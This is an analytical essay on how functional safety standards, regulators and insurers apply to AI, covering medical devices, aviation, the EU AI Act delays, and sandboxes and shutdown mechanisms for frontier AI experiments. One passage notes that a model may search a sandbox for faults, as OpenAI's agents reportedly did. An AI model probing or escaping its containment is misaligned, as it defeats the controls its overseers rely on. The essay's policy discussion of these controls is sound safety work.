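The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows more change after approval. The maker of a medical device can submit a "predetermined change control plan", which describes the planned changes, how the maker will test them and how they might affect patients. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without applying again. For example, it could retrain software that finds strokes in brain scans on images from a new scanner, if the new version passed the agreed tests. The plan can also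 cover updates that the software makes automatically.

TR 5469 applies to any industry and classifies uses of AI by their effect on safety. The classes range from AI that makes decisions within the safety system to AI that engineers have separated so well that it cannot affect safety. The report's example scheme allows AI to keep learning in use only in that last class.

| Guidance | What it leaves out | Status |
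|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles | Mopeds and vehicles not in series production | Published in December 2024 as a provisional specification |
| EASA's guidance for aviation | Models that learn in operation | Not binding; EASA proposed formal specifications in November 2025 |
| SAE and EUROCAE's joint standard for aviation | In the drafts, anything but training on labelled examples before use | Still a draft in late 2025 |
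| FDA's plans for medical devices | Changes outside the authorised plan, including a new medical purpose | Final guidance since December 2024 |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 for any industry | Learning in use wherever AI could affect safety, and class III technology there | Advisory report of 2024; a successor is in preparation |

The aviation guidance and TR 5469 both discourage systems that change after their last inspection. This is the closest safety engineers have come to agreeing to restrict a learning technique. A developer can tell in advance whether a model will keep learning in use, so this rule is much easier to follow than a ban on "dangerous abilities" that may appear only after training.

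The restriction has a drawback. Ladkin describes NASA flights in the early 2000s in which a neural network in a modified F-15 fighter kept adapting in flight. The network was meant to let a pilot fly normally after damage to some of the control surfaces. A frozen model might not cope with damage its designers had not foreseen. NASA sensibly ran the experiment with human pilots over a sparsely populated desert, but the same system would have trouble getting approval for a passenger aircraft today. Ladkin also argues that TR 5469 does not fit aircraft with such a system, because it treats a learned model as a source of knowledge that a conventional program consults, whereas this network helped steer the aircraft.

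### The EU's missing standards

The European Union's AI Act sets general requirements for high-risk AI systems, on matters such as risk management, data quality and human oversight. High-risk systems include those that keep critical infrastructure safe and AI in some regulated products, such as lifts. Harmonised standards are meant to supply the detail. The European Commission requests these standards from European standards bodies. Once the Commission has published a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a developer who follows that standard is presumed to have met the requirements it covers. Developers can show compliance in other ways, but this is usually more expensive and less certain.

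In 2023 the Commission asked two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver the AI standards by April 2025. They missed the deadline, and later in 2025 they adopted faster procedures, hoping to finish by the end of 2026. The main high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026, so companies risked having to comply before they knew what the standards would require.

The EU responded by postponing the duties. The National Law Review reported that an amending law, which took effect on 27 July 2026, delayed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for uses such as critical infrastructure and recruitment, and by one year, to 2 August 2028, for AI in regulated products. Existing product safety law applies in the meantime, but according to *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone*, the machinery standards that supported it in 2022 did not cover machine learning for safety functions.

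The postponement spared careful companies from guessing, but it also shows a risk of relying on standards. The duties were already law but started late because technical committees had not finished the standards. A company that disliked the duties could benefit from delays in a committee on which its own engineers sat.

### From products to experiments

Most safety standards apply to things that people will use, not to experiments. In March 2018 an experimental Uber car killed a woman pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Ladkin recounts that the sensors detected her, but the software kept changing its classification of her in the five seconds before the collision. Uber had also disabled the manufacturer's automatic braking. The current standards for series-production cars would not cover such a prototype, although the danger to a pedestrian is the same.

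SILs are also hard to apply to general-purpose models because a SIL belongs to a function in a particular setting. Braband and Schäbe point out that speech recognition might need a high SIL or none, depending on what the machine does with the words. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot assess this for every customer. A company that built the model into a crane could do the analysis for that crane, but it might lack the information about the model's training that an assessor would want.

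AI companies could apply these standards more easily to the equipment around a model than to the model itself. "Cut the power if nobody answers an alert within a minute" is a defined safety function, and engineers could test it as they test an emergency valve. A company could set a target for it, rehearse it and have an outside assessor check the results, without first having to predict what the model could do.

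A sandbox is harder to rate because failure targets work best for faults that occur by chance, and a model may search for faults, as OpenAI's agents did. TR 5469 mentions a sandbox as one way to prevent AI from affecting a safety function, but IEC 61508 leaves most protection against deliberate attack to separate security standards. A standard for AI experiments would have to combine safety and security rules.

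Such a standard could take a long time to write. Lundteigen recalls that when programmable controllers reached industry in the 1980s, engineers objected that software was less transparent than wired relays, hard to verify and likely to hide faults for years. The first edition of IEC 61508 appeared in 1998, the second in 2010, and the third is due about 17 years after the second. During the latest revision, *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, from the German workplace safety body KAN, reported that there was no plan to cover AI, though later drafts do refer to it.

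The IEC seeks international consensus among its national committees. This makes it harder for one company or country to write the rules to suit itself, and a standard that competitors have all accepted is easier to apply. But a rule on testing frontier models could be out of date before the committees agree on it. Faster, provisional documents such as ISO/PAS 8800 are a better template for rules on AI experiments, provided somebody revises them regularly.

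### Who could make a standard binding

The IEC describes its publications as recommendations and does not certify products, but other institutions can give them force. Ladkin notes that courts treat IEC documents as evidence of how the profession thinks things should be done, even when they contain only guidance. If an AI company ignored a published standard on sandboxes and its model damaged a hospital's computers, the hospital's lawyers would cite the standard. The threat of a lawsuit is weaker when the harm is hard to trace or too large for any company to pay for. A company could also defend itself by showing that it followed a standard, even a poor one.

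Insurers could act before an accident by refusing to cover a laboratory that had no independent assessment, or by charging it more. German statutory accident insurers took part in the workshop on assurance cases, so some of the industry already follows the subject. But insurers set prices from past losses, and there are few for frontier AI. A very rich company might also choose to go without insurance.

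Regulators have the most direct power, because they can make approval depend on following a standard or providing equivalent evidence. The nuclear industry has experience with this. ONR (2026), Britain's nuclear regulator, and safety bodies from other countries have jointly published a document on software for nuclear plants that includes a chapter on reference standards. The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, requires an outside body to assess certain safety components that use machine learning and change their own behaviour.

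These powers mostly concern what a company sells or operates. If a government made access to large computing centres conditional on meeting a standard, officials could require a tested sandbox and a working shutdown mechanism before training began. They could leave the technical details to a committee, which can revise them more easily than a legislature can. Officials would still have to decide for themselves which experiments nobody should run, because a safety standard normally assumes that someone has a good reason to build the system.
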